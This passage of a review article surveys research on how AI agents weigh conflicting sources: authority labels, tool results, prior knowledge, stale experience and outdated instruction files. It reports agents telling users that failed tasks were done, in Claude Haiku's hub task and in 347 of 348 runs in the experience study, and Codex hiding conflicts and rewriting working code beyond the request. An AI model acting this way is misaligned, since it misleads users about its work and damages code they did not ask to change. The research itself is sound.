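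Removing the authority direction worked better elsewhere, particularly in Qwen3.5, where wrong answers after a wrong note fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. But the researchers didn't test whether the models could still learn from correct notes. A model that ignored every source would do just as well on this measure, but it would be useless in an agent that has to read manuals.

### Tool results and plain text

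The type of message a claim appears in also affects whether a model accepts it. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when Kumar and Chopra put the wrong claim in a note next to the question, 41% when they put the same attribution in a block for retrieved documents, and 27% when they put it in the system message. The note was the most effective placement in all four models they tested this way. Putting a factual claim in a system message evidently doesn't make it more convincing, even though the instruction hierarchy ranks system messages highest.

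Models also respond differently to a number depending on whether a tool or a user supplies it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the right answer is 127. By Bayes' rule, a model should give full weight to the odds it assigned to the two answers before seeing the calculator's result. In the paper's arithmetic tests, all nine models gave the logarithm of those odds only 20% to 65% of its proper weight, and less when a tool supplied the number than when a user did. At 50%, a model that initially considered 127 a hundred times as likely as 137 would behave as if it were only ten times as likely.

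*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) starts from a concern about memory. An agent might guess that a customer is on the enterprise plan and save the guess. Days later, its memory tool returns the guess as a record with an identifier and a timestamp. The record looks like the result of a lookup but, like the sentence that a developer copied from the payment manual into AGENTS.md, it is only a copy and adds no new evidence.

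The three studies test a simplified version of this with Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code of an item with a meaningless name, and could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. In the first two studies, the user's opening message told the model to retrieve a particular record. The conversation history then contained a tool result and a later assistant statement. One gave a code for that item, and the other was about a different item. The table covers the trials in which the planted code was false.

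| Study | Where the false code appeared | How often Opus gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | Assistant's earlier statement | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | Assistant's earlier statement | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | Tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text announced as a record | 60 of 60 |

Opus can accept a claim that arrives in plain text rather than in a tool result. In the third study, the user announced two records in advance, one from the tool and one in plain text, and told the model to inspect both. They arrived together in the final user message, and Opus accepted the plain-text claim every time. The first two studies had suggested that tool results carry an authority that ordinary text lacks, but in those studies the tool result was the record the user had asked for, while the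 assistant's statement was an unsourced remark that nobody had requested. Opus may have favored the tool result simply because it was what the user had asked for.

The third study doesn't show that the two message types are equal, because plain text scored 60 out of 60 and the tool result could not have scored higher. Bronder also changed the system message and the structure of the conversation, so the rates are not comparable across studies. The rates also seem fairly unstable. The rate for tool results halved between the first study and the second, four days later, with the same model and task. In the first study, Opus accepted SABLE from a tool result in all eight trials but AMBER in only two.

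The "unchecked" marking left the number of false answers about the same, but when the planted code was correct, Opus gave it in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the marking. The marked version changed ten fields at once and the numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence that a warning label can make a model more hesitant without making it better at telling true records from false ones.

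In a separate run before the first study, Opus could also call a tool that looked up the correct code. It called the tool and gave the correct code in all 144 conversations, including the 96 where the planted code was false. So although Opus often accepted an unsupported record when it had nothing else to go on, it did not rely on one when it could check. However, the tool was always right, using it had no downside, and the setup encouraged the model to use it.

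Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested explicit trust markers in 450 tasks where a model chooses an agent's next action, such as whom to email. They added a claim marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external, and changed nothing else. A claim that pointed to a different action lowered the model's support for the right one by 2.08 on their log-odds scale when marked as trusted, and still lowered it by 1.10 when marked as untrusted. Switching the marker changed the chosen action in only 5.4% of these cases. But the prompts also contained good evidence for the right action, and labels may matter less when the model has other evidence.

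### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose between conflicting sources when they have no prior knowledge of the matter. They invented people, buildings and companies, and gave models two equally plausible values for a fact such as a person's nationality. They attributed the values to different invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All the models preferred a value with a source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

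Repetition could reverse this ranking. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When two different users supported the claim but the text appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's claim, and the shift was about 6 points. The second user should have had the larger effect, because repeating a claim adds no evidence. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and also prompting it to consider credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

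*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models were shown pairs of texts with the same content, attributed to different real sources, and asked which was better. Some of their preferences were sensible. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Other preferences were harder to justify. Models often treated a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle.

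These preferences are hard to remove. Khan and colleagues let models choose between news articles with left, centre and right viewpoints on 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names clearly changed which articles the models chose, but telling them not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes increased the skew. Telling a model what to look for worked better. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. An instruction such as "prefer the page that states a version number" might therefore work better than "don't be swayed by official-looking pages".

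A model's answer about which sources it trusts doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when it had to settle a conflict.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) measured how well five small open models judge authority. Its answer key for web domains was PageRank, which scores a site by how many important pages link to it. When two sites had very different scores, Qwen3-32B picked the higher-scoring one 99% of the time from the names alone. When the scores were close, it was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance. Adding text from the pages raised this to 73%. PageRank measures prominence more than accuracy, and Yao and colleagues point out that a respected specialist blog may score below a news aggregator. Most of the models in these three studies are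 small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current agents may judge sources better.

### When deference is reasonable

It is often rational to defer to a verified source. Kawada and Kellis give a formula for how much a source's claim should raise the log-odds of its answer relative to another:

log(r ÷ (1 − r)) − log ν

Here r is the chance that the source is right, and ν is the chance that a mistaken source would give this particular wrong answer if the other answer is true. When there are many possible answers, a mistaken source is unlikely to give any particular one, so a specific claim is strong evidence. This adds little support to the payment manual's claim, because if the service really counts in cents, an author who gets the unit wrong will probably write dollars, so ν is close to 1.

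The trivia questions had only two options, so ν was exactly 1, and the formula reduces to switching whenever the source is more likely to be right than the model, provided their mistakes are independent. Suppose a "verified source" is right 95% of the time. Without a note, the seven models that followed the source were right on 47% to 92% of the questions, and Gemini was right on 97%. If none of the models could tell which of their own answers were likely to be wrong, the seven should have followed the note and Gemini should have ignored it, which is fairly close to what happened.

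But models can usually estimate, at least roughly, how likely their answers are to be correct. A model that gives an answer 99% probability should still give it about 84% after the source contradicts it, so it should keep the answer. Qwen3.5 nevertheless changed the third colour of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, and OLMo-3.1 changed Barack Obama's year of birth from 1961 to 1959. These changes are harder to justify because both models were probably reliable on these facts.

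The 95% is an assumption, and the experiment can't provide a better number. Each question appeared once with a correct note and once with a wrong one, so the label was right exactly half the time. The models saw one prompt at a time and couldn't discover this. The flip rates measure how much the word "verified" influences a model, but not whether that is too much, which depends on how often such labels are right where the agent works. They also leave out how often a correct note fixed a wrong answer, so Gemini's 0.6% could reflect good judgement or a tendency to ignore notes altogether.

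Bronder's studies have a similar limit. Nothing in the conversations suggested that the planted code was false, so a model that gave it may have been doing the task competently. In the experiments with invented people and companies, neither value was true, so favouring the government agency can't count as right or wrong. Such experiments can still expose inconsistency. A model makes a mistake if a second copy of the same post sways it, however reliable social media is, or if it treats a newspaper's age differently depending on how the prompt expresses it.

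Yao and colleagues tested whether deferring to authoritative sources improves models' answers, using 120 real yes-or-no questions with known answers on topics such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages. When models first scored the pages by the apparent authority of their web addresses and kept only the highest-scoring ones, their answers improved. Qwen3-14B answered 58% of questions correctly with all ten pages and 77% with only the top one, and the other four models also improved. Choosing pages by their relevance to the question often made the answers worse. The researchers picked topics on which obscure sites are often wrong and mixed strong and weak sources, so the gain is probably larger than it would be for typical searches.

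It is also likely to be smaller for software documentation, where the most authoritative source is usually the maker's own manual. The outdated lines in the Supabase and Codex repositories were in the projects' own files. An official label can justify a high starting probability for a manual as a whole, but the correct and false lines carry the same label, so it can't help the agent tell whether the line about dollars is false.

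## When a document contradicts what the model already knows

The model can also compare a document with its prior knowledge, whatever the document's label. In the payment example, a model that saw many payment services in training will probably expect amounts in cents before it opens the manual. The manual gives amounts in dollars, which creates a context-memory conflict, and the refund program will work only if the model relies on what it learned and uses cents. If the service had switched to dollars last month and the manual were up to date, using cents would be a mistake.

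### Why the early results seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a different name or number. They counted how often a model gave the original answer anyway. Their measure, which Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, also use, is the memorisation ratio:

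original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

A model that gave the original answer to 40 questions, the substitute to 45 and something else to 15 would score 40 ÷ (40 + 45), or 47%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that Longpre's seven models kept their own answer at about that rate.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) seemed to find the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. When a fluent passage contradicted a model's own answer, the model switched to the passage's answer about 96% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata's summary. But when several passages disagreed with each other, the models tended to follow the one that matched their original answer.

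Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations:

- The model sees a document, and nothing brings up its own answer. The coherence of the document then matters most.
- The model has already committed to an answer when it meets the document. How well it knows the fact then matters most.
- The instructions settle which source to use, for example "based on this document". They then outweigh everything else.

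On this account, Longpre's and Xie's single passages both belong to the first situation and differ only in the quality of their text. Swapping one name leaves traces of the original that a passage written from scratch doesn't have. For example, a passage that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome may still mention the Seine.

To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something, each with a single false sentence. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" refer to how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The last column covers only 100 of these questions and excludes replies that matched neither answer.

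| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered, obscure | After the model had answered, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

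The claims about commitment and instructions are fairly well supported. Once a model had given its own answer, it usually resisted the document more when the subject was famous, although Gemini hardly did. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. Under the opposite instruction, three models followed the document only 6% to 12% of the time. That instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so its effect may come partly from the warning.

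The explanation of the original disagreement is weaker, because the experiment never varied coherence. It used single sentences with no supporting text, and four of the five models followed them at least 96% of the time, so recent models evidently don't need a fluent passage to change their answers. Llama followed only 72% of the sentences about famous subjects, which the framework doesn't predict. Some of the sentences it didn't follow were absurd (one made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul), but most concerned facts it had learned in training.

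The 47% may also be partly due to the models having been trained on similar questions. Longpre and colleagues found that their models kept their own answers much more often on questions similar to those in their training data than on new ones.

Some results are also hard to classify under the framework. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) found that models trained to read many passages at once rarely kept a memorised answer, with ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to a large volume of evidence overwhelming the competition between document and memory. But the comparison is with Longpre's single passages, where, under the framework's assumptions, there was no such competition.

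It is also unclear what counts as competition. When the prompt only reported the model's earlier answer ("You said..."), Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 94% and 98% of the time, and fame made little difference. Jeripity Venkata concludes that such a report doesn't create real competition in these models. That may be right, but the framework then needs a way to recognise competition other than by its results.

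### What the task calls for

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, examined the role of the task more closely. They first asked six models the same questions in several wordings to find out what each consistently believed. They then gave each model passages that supported its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

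In one task, GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It chose the expected answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

The plausible passages weren't necessarily false, because they were real passages from collections of questions that have more than one acceptable answer. The fall to 33.7% therefore shows how poorly GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to rely on its own knowledge, but not how easily a false document would mislead it.

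The models also had trouble setting aside their own beliefs. When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it believed. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on supporting ones. The contradiction made little difference only when the model just had to copy a sentence.

GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, following the false sentence only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the model, the warning about errors and the length of the text. A full passage from a real source is probably harder to ignore than one unsupported sentence, so an instruction that protects a model from a false sentence may fail against a well-written manual page.

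Sun and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief. This helped when the task called for the passage and hurt when it called for prior knowledge. Repeating the passage instead helped about as much or more in passage-only tasks and did less harm in the others.

Prior knowledge can also distort how a model judges other people's work. The researchers asked GPT-4o to grade answers against a key. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer in the key was yes, and so was the answer under review, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 examples, its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans. An agent that reviews whether a program follows its specification could make the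 same kind of mistake.

The wording of the request matters for the refund program. A model told to "make refunds work" should go by whatever is true, while a model told to "implement refunds as the manual describes" is being asked to follow the passage. The user almost certainly wants working refunds in the second case too, but a model that takes the wording literally will write the program in dollars, as the manual describes.

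### Size, fame and phrasing

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (September 2026) reported a broader test of what determines whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. They gave 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, prompts that state a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of Poland", and then ask about it.

Larger models kept their memorised answer more often, partly because small models had none to keep. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even when they weren't shown a false statement. A model that follows a document may therefore do so only because it has no memorised answer.

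17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to choose the memorised answer over the document's when the question was about a country that people write about a lot. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, how much people write about a country made no difference. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 13 percentage points on average, and one line of Ministral models rely on it more, by 21 points.

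The phrasing of the question had the largest effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted reliance on memory by 95 points, even though both prompts contained the same false statement.

Fouilhé and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from Jeripity Venkata's experiment. They replaced the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments), which made all 31 models more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 points. Coherence therefore seems to matter, but inserting unrelated text about plant cells between the statement and the question had a similar effect in some models. It raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but sometimes lowered the share by more than 25 points in other model families.

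A percentage from one prompt format is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will do inside an agent, where the manual page arrives among thousands of words of code and logs. Most of these experiments also use trivia rather than the kind of facts found in manuals. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a keynote on several years of her group's research, reports that documents changed models' answers less for facts that change over time than for facts that never change. If the same is true of software, documents would have less influence on answers about version numbers and default settings, which an agent should look up. Augenstein also reports that real retrieved documents conflict with models' knowledge less often than synthetic tests suggest, and that models resist them less.

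### Correct documents that agents don't use

In all these experiments, the model was given the document. A working agent often has to decide to open it, and a correct manual doesn't help if the agent never opens it.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real sessions with coding agents. Only 3,033 of the 94,813 recorded events (3.2%) involved documentation, including writing it, and 43% of the sessions had no such events. Most of these events involved instruction files or notes that agents had written for themselves. Forty involved references on how to call a piece of software, the category that includes the payment manual.

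The agents rarely turned to documentation when something went wrong. Across 2,034 failures, such as a failed test or a tool error, their first response was to read code in 31% of cases, retry the same action in 20%, and read documentation in 5.4%. After consulting a document, they ran a test within three events only 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% elsewhere in the same sessions. The difference remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work, so agents' tendency to read early and test late doesn't fully explain it.

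The logs cover only files in the project, not web pages, comments inside code or instruction files that the harness loads automatically, so these numbers understate how much documentation agents see. Reading the code first is also often sensible, since the code determines what the program does, but an agent usually can't read the code of an outside service like the payment system.

How much the neglect hurts performance depends on what the model already knows. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in replicas of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar, with and without the relevant documentation in the prompt. The documentation raised the share of tasks completed by 7.0 percentage points. A score that gives partial credit rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

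Documentation helped much more with a feature that was new to most of the models. In July 2025, the file-storage company Box released an interface for "hubs", which group content from different folders. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks involving hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. In one hub task without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called Collections, got empty replies and reported success anyway. With documentation, it used the right commands and checked the hub's contents.

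Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors. Documentation reduced the share of runs with hallucinations, such as invented results, by 21 percentage points, and the share with faulty reasoning by 26. With documentation, agents called the wrong endpoint (the address for a particular operation) in 0.5% of runs. No run with that error succeeded, with or without documentation.

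When the prompt included the manuals for all four services, the average score was about the same as with no manuals. On the project-management service Linear, the score was 4 points lower, perhaps because the irrelevant pages distracted the models.

Even an agent that opens the right page may not follow it. Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) describes agents that had to upgrade a project built with SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit. They edited only the version numbers in one file, but an upgrade also changes other files and has to go through each version in turn. The documentation recommended a tool that does all this. After the writers made the recommendation clearer, agents used the tool in one run out of five. The writers then added a warning that editing that file alone "will result in build failures", and agents used the tool in all five runs.

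Microsoft's explanation is that the agent forms a plan from its training before it reads the page, so a tip that doesn't contradict the plan looks optional. This resembles Jeripity Venkata's finding that models resist a document more once they have given their own answer. But the evidence is five runs per version on a single task, and nobody observed the plans directly. The warning also added information by explaining why the usual method fails, and a careful human reader might have responded the same way. The technique would presumably work just as well for a false warning, such as a claim in the payment manual that amounts in cents "will be rejected".

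### Experience that goes out of date

An agent also has knowledge from its own earlier work. The trial call that returned 2500 is good evidence of how the payment service worked that day. But if the agent saves "amounts are in cents" to a memory file and the service later switches to dollars, an updated manual will correctly contradict the note.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do in this position. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the field for an event's participants is called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version, and the researchers kept only successful attempts. The agent then got a similar task in the same conversation, on either the same version or the other one. The services accepted requests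 in the old form with the usual reply but didn't carry them out correctly, so the error was silent. The agent could search the current documentation or look up the stored record at any time.

Agents with no earlier task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of change, and agents with valid experience always succeeded. With outdated experience, success fell to between 26% and 49%. The 49% was for changes where the tool definition in the agent's input listed the new field or value. One model identified that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

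Experience made agents mostly stop searching the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing. At most 6% of experienced agents did so in any setting, whether or not their experience was valid. Ten successes with the old version are no better evidence about the new one than a single success, yet success on the new version fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

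Other forms of memory had the same problem to a lesser degree. Out-of-date experience lowered performance by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved it as a reusable script with a note, 27 when it was in a memory file, and 20 when the harness retrieved only the most relevant notes.

Documentation is often incomplete, so it can't always correct the agent. In a second set of tests, it gave only the range of a value. For example, it described priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was highest. Agents without experience relied on prior knowledge and succeeded 63% of the time. All got the month right when January was 1, but only 40% did when January was 0. Valid experience raised overall success to 100%, and out-of-date experience lowered it to 23%.

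Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies for agents with out-of-date experience in the conversation. A dash marks combinations that they didn't run.

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | – |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system message | 29% | – |
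| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| The documentation itself, in the system message | 54% | – |
| The documentation itself, beside the request | 99% | – |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | – |

The update notice gave the date of the change and pointed to the documentation, but it helped very little. An instruction to read the documentation worked almost perfectly when placed beside the request but made results worse when placed in the system message. With the instruction in the system message, 98% of agents searched the documentation in the earlier task but only 4% searched again in the final task, probably because the old version's documentation was already in the conversation and they treated it as sufficient. Where the documentation was incomplete, even the instruction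 beside the request achieved almost nothing, because every agent searched but the documentation didn't contain the answer.

Reading back the stored result doesn't depend on the documentation being complete. The agents still made the outdated request first, but they tried again after seeing, for example, an event with no participants. Among runs that made this mistake without being told to read back the result, 94 of the 97 that looked at the record recovered, while 183 of the 184 that didn't look failed. Telling agents to read back the result more than doubled the number of model calls, from about 3 per task with valid experience to 6.5 with complete documentation and 10.6 without it. A later section considers when the extra calls are worthwhile.

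An agent can reasonably reuse what worked before if services rarely change. When its experience was still valid, telling it to read the documentation added about 40% to the input and improved nothing. The service had changed in half of the test cases, which is surely far more often than an agent would encounter in practice. But the rarity of changes doesn't excuse ignoring a new field name that is already in the tool definition, or reporting success without having checked.

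An agent's success also depends on how it gained its experience. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, agents succeeded after a change 88% of the time instead of 46%, because they copied the check along with the request. Without that step, they succeeded 58% of the time. Studies that give agents a tidy, invented history may therefore underestimate the problem. However, these services were small and changed in only one detail, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. Real updates often change several things at once and cause at least some visible errors, which should make them easier to notice.

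## What agents do when their instructions are out of date

Instruction files go out of date, like an agent's own notes, but they come from the people the agent works for, and many of their lines read as commands. To find out what coding agents do with an outdated line, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Building the feature involved four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as whether to report progress with print or with logging, Python's standard system for recording messages. In every project, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified the other. The feature request didn't mention conventions.

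There were 16 kinds of choice, and each appeared in both directions. For example, some files specified print where the code used logging, and others did the reverse. A model's preference for logging therefore couldn't decide the overall result.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four runs used the project unchanged, and the other two added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

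| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that matched the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

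Without the extra sentence, 649 of the 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and only 4.2% matched the code. In the 79 runs where Claude Code reported a conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. In one final reply, it concluded that the code was at fault, listing four existing modules and the conventions they used, "which go against CLAUDE.md".

Codex behaved worse. In 60 of its 80 runs, it followed the file without mentioning any conflict. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the user had asked only for a new feature. When Xu and Wu restored each project's original tests, the tests failed after 17 of these 20 runs. In one project, Codex had replaced a data type called Column with plain text constants, so tests that imported Column could no longer run.

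With the extra sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, no agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed the tests.

### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu say agents follow the file because of the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives in a user message and the code as a tool result. Claude Code also introduces the file with a warning that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex adds no such warning and followed the file even more often, so the warning doesn't seem necessary.

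They predicted from this that agents would follow an outdated file even after noticing that the code disagrees, and that adding a sentence that itself arrives as an instruction would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, but they would also hold if the message type made no difference. Suppose an agent reads "Report warnings with print()" as a statement of what the team wants, and assumes that nobody has converted the older modules yet. It would use print and report the conflict, as Claude Code did. The extra sentence would then change its behaviour by telling it what the user wants. So the sentence is an effective remedy, but its success doesn't show that the message type caused the original behaviour.

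To do that, researchers would have to keep the line's wording the same and change only how it reaches the model. An earlier experiment comes fairly close. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in an ordinary project file called STYLE.md. One rule covered whether to store money as whole cents or decimal fractions. The existing code broke either four or all ten of the rules. The agent then wrote a series of small functions, receiving each task only after finishing the one before.

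In all 39 trials, the agent followed STYLE.md on every contested decision. The trials covered three models in one harness and a second harness built differently. In some trials, the researchers swapped the practices, so STYLE.md specified the worse one and the code showed the better one. The agents then wrote the worse code, for example by dividing money into decimal fractions and using a clock without a time zone.

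The swap matters because an agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates estimates of obedience. The 12 models they tested followed between 72% and 86% of the rules they were given, but did worse on rules that went against their usual habits, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Habit can't explain the result of the swap, in which agents wrote good or bad code depending on which STYLE.md called for.

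The agents presumably opened both STYLE.md and the code with a tool. If so, both arrived as tool results, and the agents still followed the file over the code every time. So a written convention can probably override the code without being in a user message. However, the tasks apparently included an instruction to reread STYLE.md, which may have given the file some of the user's authority. Bronder's experiments had a similar complication, since the user had told Claude Opus 5 to retrieve the record that it often accepted. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the file because of its authority, its prose form or the order in which they read things.

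Xu and Wu also cite a smaller experiment from *Harness-IF*, in which nine models received conflicting rules in different places. The models generally followed rules in system prompts, project files and user requests over rules in descriptions of tools and skills. This fits Xu and Wu's account only loosely, because a tool description isn't a tool result, and because the experiment tested conflicts between rules, whereas the code in their projects contains no rule.

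The wording of the line may matter as much as its position. Kumar and Chopra found that a factual claim was less persuasive in a system message than in a note beside the question, so a high rank seems to help commands more than claims. Neither Xu and Wu nor Mohammadi and colleagues compared "Use print" with "We use print" in the same place. If agents obeyed the command but checked the description against the code, teams could prevent much of the problem by phrasing descriptions of their code as statements instead of commands.

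### Whether following the file was a mistake

Xu and Wu deliberately made their files outdated, but an agent had no obvious way to know this. The same two conventions appeared in both directions, with either one in the file and the other in the code, and the agent worked unattended, so it couldn't ask. If a team moves from print to logging and forgets to update its file, the file will specify print while the code uses logging. The same mismatch appears when a team has just decided to move from logging to print, but then new code should follow the file. Cases like the second are fairly common, since Ghimire and Damian found that existing code already broke 18% of the rules they studied when those rules were written.

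Real instruction files rarely help an agent tell these cases apart. Zarzycki (2026) surveyed 22,854 popular and active repositories in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder. In an average project with such a file, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and the rest were references such as commands. Of the statements that directed the agent to do something, 74.0% gave no reason. A reason would often give the agent something to check. If a file specified print "because our log viewer can't read the logging format", an agent could check whether the team still used that viewer.

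A language model assigned these categories. When Zarzycki labelled a small sample by hand, the hand labels matched the models' labels on whether a statement was a description or a rule only 82% to 83% of the time. If human and model labels differ this often when sorting statements is the only task, an agent in the middle of other work will sometimes sort them wrongly too.

Claude Code's behaviour therefore seems defensible. It used the written convention in new code, left the old code alone and told the user about the conflict. A new employee with nobody to ask might well do the same. The 90.1% measures how often agents obeyed the file, not how often they made a mistake. Codex's behaviour is harder to defend, because it usually hid the conflict from the user and sometimes broke working code.

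Some conventions also affect whether the program works. If new code mixes up cents and dollars, the totals will be wrong. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for only two of the 16 kinds of choice, money and configuration. Perhaps it departed from the file because the new code had to work with values that were already stored, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Obedience is also harder to excuse when an instruction depends on a factual claim. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested five models on repairing code with a correct diagnosis of the fault, an incorrect diagnosis, or only their own reasoning. The models did worst with incorrect diagnoses, even though they overwhelmingly recognised that these didn't identify the real cause when asked to classify them. A wrong diagnosis can't be a team's preference, so following it was a mistake. But recognising an error when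 asked about it is easier than noticing it during a repair, so the models may not have noticed the errors while they worked.

The extra sentence would cause new mistakes where the file is right and the code is wrong. For example, an agent given this sentence would keep using the component library that one of Ghimire and Damian's teams had banned but not yet removed. Xu and Wu tested the sentence only in projects where the file was out of date.

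### Outdated paths and commands

An outdated path is a clearer case than an outdated convention, because no team wants its agents to look in a folder that no longer exists. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three lines from active projects. Each was correct when developers wrote it, became false when they moved some code, and stayed in its file through every later edit.

- In pyflow, the line is the test command that stopped working when its folder moved.
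- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the line names the file that defines a particular interface. That definition is now in a different file.
- In aghub, the line is part of a procedure for adding support for an agent, and it names a folder that has moved to another part of the project. A second instruction file in the same repository already gives the new location.

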